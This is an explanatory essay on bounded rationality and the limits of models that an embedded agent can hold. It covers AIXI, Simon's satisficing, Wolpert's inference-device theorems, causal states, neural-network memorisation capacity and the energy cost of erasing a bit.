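# Bounded rationality and the limits of the models an embedded agent can hold

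## What is an embedded agent, and what does bounded rationality mean?

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it models and acts on. People, robots and programs running on real computers are all embedded agents. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so its memory, computing time and energy are limited. Bounded rationality is rationality that takes those limits into account. The American social scientist Herbert Simon set out the idea in 1955, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, as a correction to economics. Much later, researchers on embedded agency came to the same difficulty from mathematics, by asking how much of the theory of ideal agents still holds when the agent is part of the world it reasons about.

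### Agents, models and Bayesian updating

An agent is a system that receives observations, keeps an internal state and chooses actions. The environment is whatever those observations come from and those actions affect. For a delivery robot, the observations are camera images, the actions are turns of its wheels, and the environment is the town. A model is an internal structure that an agent uses to predict observations or the results of actions, such as the robot's street map.

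An agent rarely knows for certain which world it is in. The standard treatment gives it a hypothesis space, meaning the set of possible worlds to which it gives some probability, and a rule for shifting those probabilities as evidence arrives. The rule is Bayes' law. For a hypothesis $h$ and a piece of evidence $e$,

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}.$$

Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. An agent takes one without looking, so each hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/2. It tosses the coin and sees heads. The two-headed coin always lands heads and the fair coin does half the time, so the overall probability of heads was 3/4. The probability of the two-headed hypothesis therefore rises to (1 × 1/2) ÷ 3/4, or 2/3. It reaches 4/5 after a second head and 1024/1025 after ten heads in a row. If any toss lands tails, the probability drops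 to zero and stays there.

The arithmetic is easy because there are only two coins to consider. Each hypothesis assigns a definite probability to every observation, and the true coin is one of the two, an assumption called realizability. The example also assumes that the agent can hold every possibility in memory, which usually goes unstated when there are only two.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to explain what changes at full scale. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so to him the game is a function that turns a sequence of button presses into a sequence of pixels. He is clever enough to hold every game he might be playing entirely in his head. He may be unsure which one he is playing, but he always knows how each would respond to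 given button presses. He does not need to think about himself, because his brain is not part of the game. Alexei is a dualistic agent, meaning an agent that stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed input and output channels.

Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to affect. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways she differs from Alexei: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of much the same kinds of parts as everything else. These differences overlap. Emmy can rebuild herself because she has parts, and a large enough world might contain copies of her, which would make it unclear which outputs are hers. Even choosing is puzzling for Emmy, because her action is part of the world she is reasoning about, while Alexei just looks for the best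 input to a function.

Size is the difference that most directly affects models. According to *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant worked, an agent larger than its environment can hold an exact model of it, think through the consequences of every course of action, and, when uncertain, represent every way the environment might be. Emmy can do none of these in any straightforward way. Bayesian reasoning starts with many complete models of the world and rules out those that the evidence contradicts, but Emmy has no room for even one such model.

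### AIXI, the dualistic agent in one line

There is an exact mathematical version of Alexei. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 and called it AIXI. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which the environment sends the agent a number, the reward, along with each observation. In noughts and crosses the reward might be +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AIXI's choice at step $k$ is

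$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, and $m$ is the last step that counts. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

$U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and $q$ is a program for it. Each program is one hypothesis about the environment. It takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The rightmost sum covers only programs that reproduce everything the agent has received so far and then continue with one particular imagined future. Excluding the programs that contradict the past is the Bayesian step, done for every program at once.

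The weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the chance that $\ell(q)$ tosses of a fair coin would spell out the program $q$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1024 and a 13-bit program gets 1/8192, so if both fit the evidence, the shorter one counts eight times as much. Ray Solomonoff introduced this weighting of hypotheses in the 1960s, and predicting with it is called Solomonoff induction.

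The square bracket adds up the rewards from now to the end. In the alternating signs to its left, each $\sum$ takes a weighted sum over what the environment might send next, each $\max$ selects the agent's best reply, and $\arg\max$ returns the first action of the best plan. The formula omits the denominator in Bayes' law because dividing every option by the same number would not change which one is best.

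If a predictor that already knows the true law makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most $E + O(\sqrt{E})$, according to *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). For example, if the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most about 100 more, up to a constant factor. The result holds for data from a computable source, meaning one whose probabilities a program could compute.

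AIXI is uncomputable. To evaluate the rightmost sum, a machine would have to find out which programs output the agent's history. It could run them and wait, but some run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives this halting problem as the reason that AIXI is incomputable. Each environment in the sum is an ordinary program that a computer could run, but no computer can evaluate the sum over all of them. AIXI is therefore missing from its own hypothesis space, because every hypothesis there is a program and no program computes what AIXI does.

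In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes AIXI as closer to a definition than to an algorithm. It is "only limit-computable", which means that a machine could at best output a series of guesses that eventually settles, with no signal that it has settled. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter called uncomputability the model's major drawback and offered a reduced version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length *l* and runs them only up to time *t*. That version is computable, but there are $2^l$ bit strings of length *l*, which gives about $10^{30}$ candidates at 100 bits.

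MIRI objects that AIXI defines rationality using an agent far bigger than the world it learns about, and that an embedded agent faces problems such an agent never does. The fact that nobody can run AIXI would not matter much on its own, since theorists often study idealisations that nobody can run.

### Storage, time and energy

"Too small for its world" can mean three things, and discussions often run them together.

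The first is storage, or whether a model fits in memory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that human short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work that puts the figure nearer four.

Time is a separate limit from memory, because an agent may be able to store a model easily and still take too long to use it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 30 million years to check them all.

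Energy also limits an embedded agent. Every step of a physical computation uses energy, so a calculation may not be worth doing even when the agent has the memory and time for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a 1967 example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the person already knows, so strict Bayesian theory requires the person to work it out, even if the work costs more than the prize. Savage was writing about the cost of thinking in general, which for a machine includes the cost of electricity.

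An agent can often use less of one limited resource by using more of another. A printed table of π's first million digits makes any of them quick to look up but fills a book, while a program that computes them is short but slow.

### Measuring knowledge in bits

To compare what a memory can hold with what a world contains, both need the same unit. Claude Shannon's information theory supplies it. The entropy of a variable $X$ is the uncertainty about its value, in bits:

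$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a toss of a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0 because the result is certain. A toss of a bent coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of about 0.81 bits. Lossless compression can shrink a record of a thousand such tosses to an average of roughly 811 bits, but no further.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

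$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. If an agent correctly writes down the result of a fair toss, its note and the toss share 1 bit. If it writes down the result of some unrelated toss, they share nothing.

The drawer with the two coins is a case in between. Before any toss, the agent has 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin it holds. Three times in four it will see heads, which leaves odds of 2/3 to 1/3 and an entropy of 0.918 bits. One time in four it will see tails, and then it knows which coin it holds. On average 0.689 bits of uncertainty remain, so a single toss carries about 0.311 bits of information about the coin. This quantity is symmetric, so the agent would learn as much about the toss from knowing the coin. It also never exceeds the entropy of either variable. A memory of $n$ bits can therefore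 share at most $n$ bits with the world outside it, however good the agent's sensors are.

### Bounded rationality and satisficing

Simon criticized the idea of "economic man", the chooser in standard economic theory. According to his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), the theory assumes that this chooser knows all the alternatives, can compute what follows from each, is certain how much they will value the results, and can compare those results on a single scale. His 1955 paper had proposed treating the chooser's own limits as part of the situation. An animal's top speed restricts what it can do, just as a fence does, and Simon treated limits on computation the same way.

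His everyday example was a person selling a house, who has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. The optimal rule is to accept an offer only if it is at least as high as the price the seller would get on average by waiting and following the same rule on the remaining days. Suppose each day brings one offer of $10,000, $16,000 or $19,000 with equal chances, and the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. Waiting until the last day would bring $15,000 on average, so the day before it the seller should take $16,000. A seller who follows this rule with two days left will get about $16,667 on average, so one day earlier the seller should turn the same $16,000 down. The method works backwards from the last day and requires the odds of every offer on every remaining day.

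Real sellers don't know those odds. Simon suggested that they start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers come in, until an offer meets it. In 1956 he named this satisficing, which means searching through the options until one meets an aspiration level and then stopping. The phrase "bounded rationality" followed in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In two chess positions that Simon worked through, satisficing by looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one cut those $10^{24}$ variations to fewer than 100.

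One worry about satisficing is how to set the aspiration level. If it is too low, the satisficer buys the first car on the lot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that finding a sensible level may be as hard as optimising. Simon's answer was that the level adjusts, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they aren't. This works better for someone who sees a series of offers than for someone who chooses only once.

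Many economists instead kept the assumption that people maximise and included the cost of searching in the calculation. Simon objected that people would then have to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation that is already too complicated for them. This dispute still shapes the field. An agent is boundedly optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run in a given class of environments. This definition applies maximisation to the choice of the agent's program rather than to its single decisions.

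In his Nobel lecture, Simon also said that a decision maker short of computing power can find the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. In both cases the agent works from a model that leaves out parts of the world, and so does Emmy. The remaining questions are what exactly the limits of storage, time and energy rule out, how an agent should form beliefs and choose when it cannot follow the Bayesian rules as written, and whether it should use its memory for one model of everything or for several partial models for different situations.

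## Can part of a world contain a complete model of the whole?

Suppose a world consists of $N$ bits and an agent consists of $n$ of those bits. There are $2^N$ possible worlds, but the agent has only $2^n$ possible states, so it cannot have a different state for each world. For example, a 3-bit agent in a 10-bit world has 8 possible states, while there are 1,024 possible worlds. Each state is compatible with 128 worlds, and the agent is identical in all of them. Each additional bit outside the agent doubles the number of worlds compatible with each state.

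Better sensors would not let the agent's three bits distinguish more than eight states, but the agent can choose what to record. It could copy any three of the seven bits outside it, or store how many of the seven are 1, since there are eight possible totals. The total would be an incomplete model of everything outside the agent, because it depends on all seven bits but usually doesn't determine which ones are 1.

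### A map that has to include itself

A larger agent, with 5 of the 10 bits, could copy the other five exactly. But a complete model would also have to include the agent, since it is part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a fully detailed self-model would take up as much room as the agent itself, leaving none for the rest of the world.

If a map painted on the ground in a town square shows everything in the town, it has to show the square, the map itself, the map's picture of the map, and so on. On an ideal surface, the copies could keep shrinking towards a single point. A memory with a finite number of bits can't hold an endless series of copies. Once it holds a separate record of every one of its own bits, it has no space left for anything else.

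### Short laws and self-reproducing programs

In both arguments, a model is a replica, with some part of the agent representing each part of the world. The best reply is that a model can be much shorter than the thing it describes.

A simple world might consist of a row of 1,000 cells, each on or off, and a rule that sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be on or off in eight combinations, so a table of eight bits specifies the whole rule. If the world starts with a single cell on and the rule runs until there are 1,000 rows, the history is a million bits long, but a short program can generate all of it. An agent inside a much larger history of this kind could easily store such a program. The program would not need to mention the agent, because running it would produce the agent as part of the history.

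The reply depends on the world having short laws, and most possible worlds don't. Fewer than $2^{N-10}$ programs are more than ten bits shorter than an $N$-bit world, so fewer than one world in a thousand has a description that short. No agent can be ready for all $2^N$ worlds, but an agent in one of the few with a short description might hold an exact description of its own world. The success of physics is some reason to think our world is one of these, although its starting conditions may take far more bits to write down than its laws.

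There is also an answer to the regress. Consider this instruction:

Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out all of it, including the quoted part. It doesn't need an endless series of smaller copies, because the same words appear once without quotation marks, as the instruction, and once inside them, as the text it works on.

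The American logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version in 1938, his second recursion theorem. Take any computable procedure $f$ that needs the source code of a program and some data $x$. There is then a program $e$ that gives, for every $x$,

$$e(x) = f(e, x).$$

A programmer can therefore write any program as if it already had its own full source code. John von Neumann later designed a pattern of cells that makes an extra copy of itself without destroying itself, which people had argued no physical system could do. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, describes von Neumann's proof as essentially identical to Kleene's.

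David Wolpert asked whether a computer could simulate its whole universe, itself included. He assumes that a program could calculate how the universe changes, and that the universe contains a computer that can run any program and extend its memory as needed. Let $f(p, x)$ be the state of the entire universe at a chosen time $t$ if the computer starts with program $p$ and everything outside it starts in state $x$. Kleene's theorem implies that some program $e$ outputs $f(e, x)$, which includes the computer's own state at time $t$, when it was running $e$.

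One of Wolpert's examples shows how a computer can come to store the state that the whole universe, including the computer, had at an earlier time $t$. The computer reads in the state of its surroundings and then only counts until $t$. Its own state at $t$ is easy to record because its memory contains only the starting data and the counter. After $t$, it uses the starting data to work out what its surroundings were like at $t$. Wolpert calls this a mild kind of cheating. In another version, the computer repeats the procedure continually, so that it is always calculating.

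The simulation always finishes after the moment it simulates. If it finished by time $t$, the memory at $t$ would have to equal a record of the surroundings together with that same memory, and such a record is longer than the memory. The painted map has the same problem. The delay avoids it by letting the computer describe an earlier, smaller version of itself. The computer's memory must also be able to grow, and in Wolpert's model it has no upper limit, while the surroundings have a fixed, finite number of states. An agent that never has more than $n$ of its world's $N$ bits cannot simulate its world this way, so his result does not overturn the counting argument.

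### A description and its consequences

A complete model could mean a description from which everything about the world follows, or a worked-out answer to every question about it. Short laws can give an agent a complete description without giving it the answers. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a small agent might know the true physics and initial conditions of its world, but say it might only be able to infer the consequences very roughly.

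In the world of cells, an agent could store the eight-bit law and not have room to write down a single row. It would also have to work out where in the history it is, which takes about 20 bits if there are a million possible places. For some rules, the only known way to find a distant row is to compute every row before it. The world produces each row in a single step, but an agent built out of some of the cells needs many steps to calculate one, so it falls further behind the longer it tries and can't use its exact model to predict what will happen.

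The person in Savage's example who has to bet on a remote digit of π is in a similar position. Theorists call this logical uncertainty, meaning that a person is unsure about consequences of their beliefs that they have not computed.

### Wolpert's inference devices

More memory and a faster processor would let an agent work out more of the consequences, but some of its predictions would still fail. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who has to map the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route from the one it shows, so no amount of surveying can make the map accurate.

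In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) had already proved a theorem about this kind of problem without assuming hostile builders. The paper starts from the fact that observing, predicting and remembering have the same structure. In each case, someone sets up equipment to address a question, and the equipment produces an answer. Because the person and the equipment are both inside the universe, the universe's history determines both the question and the answer.

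The formal version starts with a set $U$ of possible histories of the universe. Each history $u$ covers all of space and time. An inference device is a pair of functions on these histories:

- The setup function $X(u)$ gives the way the device is set up in history $u$, including the question it has to answer.
- The conclusion function $Y(u)$ gives the device's answer in that history, which is 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no".

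The device is meant to find out the value of a third function, $\Gamma(u)$, such as the state of the sky at noon. For each possible value $\gamma$, the correct answer to the yes-or-no question "Is $\Gamma(u)$ equal to $\gamma$?" is $\delta_\gamma(\Gamma(u))$, which is 1 if $\Gamma(u) = \gamma$ and −1 otherwise.

The device weakly infers $\Gamma$ if, for every value $\gamma$, there is some setup $x$ that guarantees a correct answer:

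$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; Y(u) = \delta_\gamma(\Gamma(u)) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives an example with only three possible histories. The example uses only numbers, which the table replaces with weather.

| History | Setup $X$ | Sky at noon $\Gamma$ | Answer $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | "Is it clear?" | clear | yes |
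| b | "Is it cloudy?" | clear | no |
| c | "Is it clear?" | cloudy | no |

When the question is "Is it clear?", the device correctly answers "yes" in history a and "no" in history c. When the question is "Is it cloudy?", the only possible history is b, where the device correctly answers "no". The device therefore weakly infers the state of the sky. The second question is fairly easy to get right, since no history combines it with a cloudy sky.

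### The question that defeats any device

Now let the quantity be the device's own answer, so that $\Gamma = Y$, and ask the device whether its answer will be "no". If it answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer was not "no", and if it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer was "no". The setup for this question would have to guarantee that $Y(u) = -Y(u)$, which is impossible when $Y$ is 1 or −1. Every device therefore has at least one quantity that it cannot infer.

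The proof does not depend on physics or computing power. It holds even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum mechanics, and for machines that could solve problems no ordinary computer can. Wolpert adds that it also holds if the device answers after the event or already has the correct value in its program. The device must still answer "yes" or "no", and giving either answer makes that answer false. His self-simulating computer avoids the contradiction because it reports on an earlier state of itself rather than on the answer it is giving.

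Wolpert applies the result to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim that an intellect knowing every force and position in nature would know the future as well as the past. If such an intellect is part of the universe, there is something it can't reliably predict, even if the universe is deterministic. It wouldn't help to add a second intellect for the questions the first can't answer and an overseer to choose between them, because the whole team would count as one device with one final answer, and the same result would apply to it.

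The limit depends on the device. A bystander may find it easy to predict that a particular machine will answer "no". Wolpert proves that if the possible histories can be listed, then for any quantity with three or more possible values, some device weakly infers it.

### Two devices that try to infer each other

Suppose Alice and Bob are inference devices, and each can weakly infer the other's answer. We ask Bob whether Alice's answer is "yes", and we ask Alice whether Bob's answer is "no". Bob is right only if their answers are the same, and Alice is right only if they are different. They cannot both be right, so at least one of them cannot weakly infer the other's answer.

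This argument works only if the two questions can come up together. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur alongside every setup of the other. He proves that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other. In a group of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the rest. Devices that are not distinguishable can sometimes infer each other. For example, if a single switch sets up both machines, it might never give Alice and Bob their questions at the same time.

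Wolpert shows that three devices can infer one another in a circle, with the first inferring the second, the second the third, and the third the first, even when any two of them are distinguishable, though two distinguishable devices can't infer each other. The circle is impossible if every combination of all three setups can occur.

Wolpert also defines a stronger relation, strong inference, which resembles one computer emulating another. A device strongly infers another if it can force the other into any setup and correctly answer questions about the other's conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. A universe can therefore contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others, a result Wolpert jokingly includes in a "monotheism theorem".

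### How much the theorems rule out

Wolpert's theorems guarantee that each device fails on some question, but they don't show that it fails on most useful ones. If a second, distinguishable device can infer the first, and the two do not simply give equivalent answers, then there are at least three different yes-or-no quantities that the first cannot infer. Three is only a minimum, but nothing in the proof connects those quantities with anything a person would want to know. For example, a weather computer might predict rain correctly every day even if it can't say whether its next answer will be "no".

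The limit matters more when a prediction affects the thing it is about. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who both want to win cannot both reliably predict each other's moves. But a prediction can often allow for its own effects. A traffic service might forecast a 20-minute delay, knowing that the forecast will divert some drivers and that the remaining traffic will produce a 20-minute delay. Wolpert rejects an earlier writer's claim that a prediction about a person's future can never account for that person learning of it, citing the mathematics of adaptive control. The traffic service would be in the mapmaker's position only if drivers' reactions to every forecast it could give would make that forecast wrong.

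The theorems also concern answers guaranteed to be right in every possible history. When Wolpert assigns probabilities to the histories and asks only for answers that are usually right, the limit on two devices becomes much weaker. In one of his examples, two distinguishable devices infer each other with accuracy arbitrarily close to perfect, because the combinations of questions they would get wrong hardly ever occur. He calls the original theorem "barely true" in this setting. The limit is stricter if the two setups are statistically independent. With two equally likely setups for each device, and accuracy measured on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than tossing a coin, the product of their accuracies is at most 1/4. Each could score 1/2, for example, by answering one question perfectly and guessing at the other.

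Wolpert himself states the main problem with the definition of weak inference. A device counts as inferring a quantity if some setup always produces the right answer, even if that setup belongs to a question about something else, so the device can be right by accident. This weakens the results about what devices can do, though not the impossibility results, since a device that fails such an easy test would also fail a harder one. To show that some device can infer a quantity with three or more values, Wolpert uses one that has a different setup for every history of the universe and answers "yes" in only one of them. Setting up that device amounts to choosing the whole history in advance, which is not much like measuring or predicting.

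Wolpert also calls some of the proofs "almost trivial" and says they are interesting for what they imply. The central proof is a version of the liar paradox. A sceptic could say it shows only that the one-word answer is faulty, not that there is a gap in what the device has worked out about the world. That objection is somewhat convincing where the device could have written the correct value on a second screen. It is less convincing for the theorem about Alice and Bob, where each question is about somebody else.

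### From inference to knowledge

In his 2017 paper, Wolpert bases a definition of knowledge on weak inference. Weak inference is not enough because a device could pass the test by only ever saying what colour the sky is not. He therefore considers a set of histories, such as those in which the sky over Greenwich is blue and cloudless with the sun low. To know over that set that the sky is blue, Bob must be able to weakly infer the sky's colour in general. Within the set, he must answer "yes" when he asks himself whether it is blue and "no" when he asks about any other colour. He must also ask each of these questions in at least one history in the set.

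This definition excludes some odd cases of knowledge. A rock on the moon is warm when it is in sunlight, so its temperature carries information about the sun. Standard formal theories of knowledge represent what an agent knows by the set of worlds it considers possible. With a suitable choice of sets, the rock would count as knowing whether it is in sunlight. Under Wolpert's definition it does not know this, because it cannot answer questions.

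The limits on inference also apply to knowledge. For every device there is some quantity whose value it never knows, whichever histories one considers. Of any two distinguishable devices, at least one never knows what the other has concluded.

The larger change concerns logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one believes. Suppose someone multiplies two huge primes and tells an agent the result. Only one pair of primes has that product, so on the standard theories the agent already knows both primes, even if it has no computer. On Wolpert's definition, an agent can know one fact, and know that it implies a second, without knowing the second. To know the second fact, the agent must also be able to answer questions about it. An agent that knows the exact laws of its world can therefore be ignorant of most of what will happen there. The definition does not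 specify how confident such an agent should be about a consequence it has not worked out.

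## What do memory, computing time and energy each cost a model?

An agent that cannot model its whole world can still predict parts of it. The memory this takes depends on how much of the past helps predict the future. Someone who has watched a million tosses of a fair coin can forget all of them and predict the next toss just as well. To predict when a traffic light will change, a waiting driver needs to know only its colour and how long it has been showing that colour.

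In 1989 the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young turned this idea into a measure of memory. Their theory, computational mechanics, gives the smallest memory needed to predict as well as possible an endless string of symbols that a source produces according to fixed odds.

### Causal states

Two pasts, $a$ and $b$, are causally equivalent if they give the same odds for everything that could follow:

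$$a \sim b \quad \text{if} \quad P(\text{future} \mid a) = P(\text{future} \mid b).$$

A causal state is a set of pasts that all give the same odds for the future. An agent that knows only the current causal state can therefore predict as well as one with a complete record. The statistical complexity of a source is the entropy of its causal states, where each state's probability is the fraction of time the source spends in it. A fair coin has one causal state and a complexity of 0 bits. A source that alternates between 0 and 1 has two causal states and a complexity of 1 bit.

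Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that a model can't predict a process equally well with less memory than it needs to track the process's causal states, which group together histories that call for the same forecast. A model that merged two causal states would give the same forecast in situations that call for different ones, and splitting a state would use more memory without changing any forecast.

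The golden mean process is a standard example. It produces 0s and 1s. After a 0, the next symbol is always 1, and after a 1, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There are 2 allowed strings of one symbol, 3 of two, 5 of three and 8 of four, and the ratio between successive counts approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618.

Only the last symbol affects the odds of the next one, so the process has two causal states. Let $q$ be the fraction of symbols that are 1s. A 1 follows every 0 and half of the 1s, so $q = (1-q) + q/2$, which gives $q = 2/3$. The process therefore spends two-thirds of its time in the state that follows a 1 and one-third in the state that follows a 0, and its statistical complexity is 0.918 bits. A single device would still need one whole bit to store the state, because 0.918 bits is the average per copy when many copies are compressed together.

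This memory removes only some of the uncertainty about the next symbol. Two-thirds of all symbols are 1s, so the uncertainty is 0.918 bits without the memory. With it, the uncertainty is 1 bit after a 1 and zero after a 0, which averages 0.667 bits. The memory therefore removes 0.252 bits. Because only the last symbol matters, this is all the information that the past shares with the future. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) gives the exact values as $\log_2 3 - 2/3$ for the memory and $\log_2 3 - 4/3$ for the shared information.

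The agent needs more than 0.252 bits of memory. Two-thirds of the time, the next symbol is 1. When it is, the symbol before it was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and no later symbol will show which. On average, 0.667 bits of the memory can't be recovered from the symbols that follow. The agent can't discard those bits in advance, because it doesn't yet know what the next symbol will be.

A causal state can also differ from a record of recent symbols. In the even process, 1s always come in runs of even length. In the middle of a run, an agent has to know whether it has seen an odd or an even number of 1s so far. No fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to tell, since a run can be longer, but a single yes-or-no note is enough. An agent that starts watching during a run has to wait for a 0 before it can make the note. According to *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014),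 this process also has a complexity of 0.918 bits, but its past and future share all of it, because the number of 1s still to come in the run eventually reveals which state the process was in.

Some sources have infinitely many causal states. For example, if a source emits a run of 0s of random length and then an equally long run of 1s, a perfect predictor must be able to count without limit. An embedded agent has finite memory, so it will lose count in a long enough run. If long runs are rare, it can still predict almost as well as a perfect predictor.

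Statistical complexity measures only the memory that changes as symbols arrive, but the agent must also store the rules that turn a state into a forecast. Those rules fit in one sentence for the golden mean process, but the rules and facts needed to predict English text or the course of a disease take far more space.

### How much a neural network can store

A neural network stores what it has learned in many adjustable numbers called parameters. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how many bits of data each parameter can hold. They trained small language models, which are networks that predict text, on strings of randomly chosen symbols. These strings have no patterns to learn, so a network can predict one better than chance only if it has stored something about that particular string.

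The entropy of such data is known exactly. The trained network allows a shorter description of the strings, and the number of bits saved is the amount it has memorised. As the datasets grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 bits with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the memory used per parameter increased the amount memorised by only about 9%.

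The networks in that comparison had between 80,000 and 6.9 million parameters. If the same figure holds for a network with 8 billion parameters, it can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a network of that size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. Text can't be compressed nearly that much, so the network has to lose most of the detail. In their experiments on real text, networks memorised individual passages until they were full. When given more data than that, they memorised less about each passage and began to learn patterns that many passages share.

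Other measurements give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to networks of six widths, in 96 training runs, and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used invented facts instead of random strings and found about 2 bits per parameter after a network had seen each fact 1,000 times. Storing each parameter in 8 bits made no difference, but storing it in 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Capacity depends on a network's design and training as well as on the hardware.

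How much knowledge these capacities amount to is also uncertain. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that the 14 billion bits in a network with 7 billion parameters are more than enough to hold the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much less optimistic estimate that a network would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in the Wikidata database in 100 passes through it.

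### The time it takes to check beliefs

An agent may have room for its beliefs and still not have time to check whether they contradict one another. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, estimated that a human mind holds about three million items, including words, faces, skills and two million memories of particular events. These would fit in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, if a fifth of the connections between its neurons stored one bit each. By his estimate, the cortex has 10 billion neurons with about 5,000 connections each, so it could then hold ten million items of a million bits, or about 60 typed pages, each.

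The simplest way to check beliefs for consistency is a truth table. Suppose someone believes that the match is off if it rains, that it is raining, and that the match is on. These beliefs involve two basic propositions, one about rain and one about the match. Each can be true or false, so the table has four lines. No line makes all three beliefs true, so they are inconsistent. A third proposition would double the table to eight lines, and $n$ propositions need $2^n$ lines.

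Cherniak imagined an ideal computer that checks one line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, about $3 \times 10^{-24}$ seconds. He took the universe to be 20 billion years old, so the computer could have checked about $2 \times 10^{41}$ lines since the big bang. A truth table for 138 independent propositions has more than $3 \times 10^{41}$ lines, so the computer could not have finished checking it.

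This happens because the work grows exponentially, doubling with every new proposition. A machine twice as fast can handle only one more proposition in the same time, and a machine a million times faster can handle only 20 more. Astronomers now put the age of the universe at 13.8 billion years, about a third less than Cherniak assumed. This reduces the largest table his computer could have finished from 137 propositions to 136.

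Truth tables are a particularly slow method, though. Most people would notice the contradiction about the match without listing four possibilities. Programs called SAT solvers use similar shortcuts and can often handle many thousands of propositions. But nobody has found a method that is fast in every case. Most computer scientists think there isn't one, which would follow from the conjecture that P ≠ NP. This conjecture remains unproved (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computational Complexity Theory*).

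The time needed to check beliefs also depends heavily on how they are connected. If 140 propositions fall into 14 groups of ten, and no belief connects two groups, an agent can check each group separately, which takes 14 × 1,024, or 14,336, truth-table lines. Real beliefs don't divide so neatly, but Cherniak (1983) argued in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* that a large memory must have compartments to be usable at all.

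Given enough time, truth tables can show whether a conclusion follows from premises when the sentences are built with words such as "and", "or" and "not". But Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that once sentences also contain "all" and "some", no procedure can always determine whether a conclusion follows, even with unlimited time. Cherniak points out that standard models of rationality require an agent that can do this.

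### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a device must give off when it erases a bit. Imagine a memory that consists of a box with one gas molecule inside. The molecule is on the left if the memory holds a 0 and on the right if it holds a 1. To reset the memory to 0 without looking inside, someone can slowly push a piston in from the right until only the left half is open to the molecule. The molecule keeps striking the piston, so pushing it in takes work. At a constant temperature $T$, the work is

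$$W = kT \ln 2,$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The molecule has no more energy at the end than it had at the start, so all of the work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this comes to about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules.

The bound applies to every kind of memory because it follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Erasing a random bit lowers the entropy of the memory, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much.

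Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation reversibly, without erasing information, if it keeps enough of a record to run the steps backwards. This saves energy but uses more memory. Once an embedded agent's memory is full, the agent must overwrite something to record a new observation.

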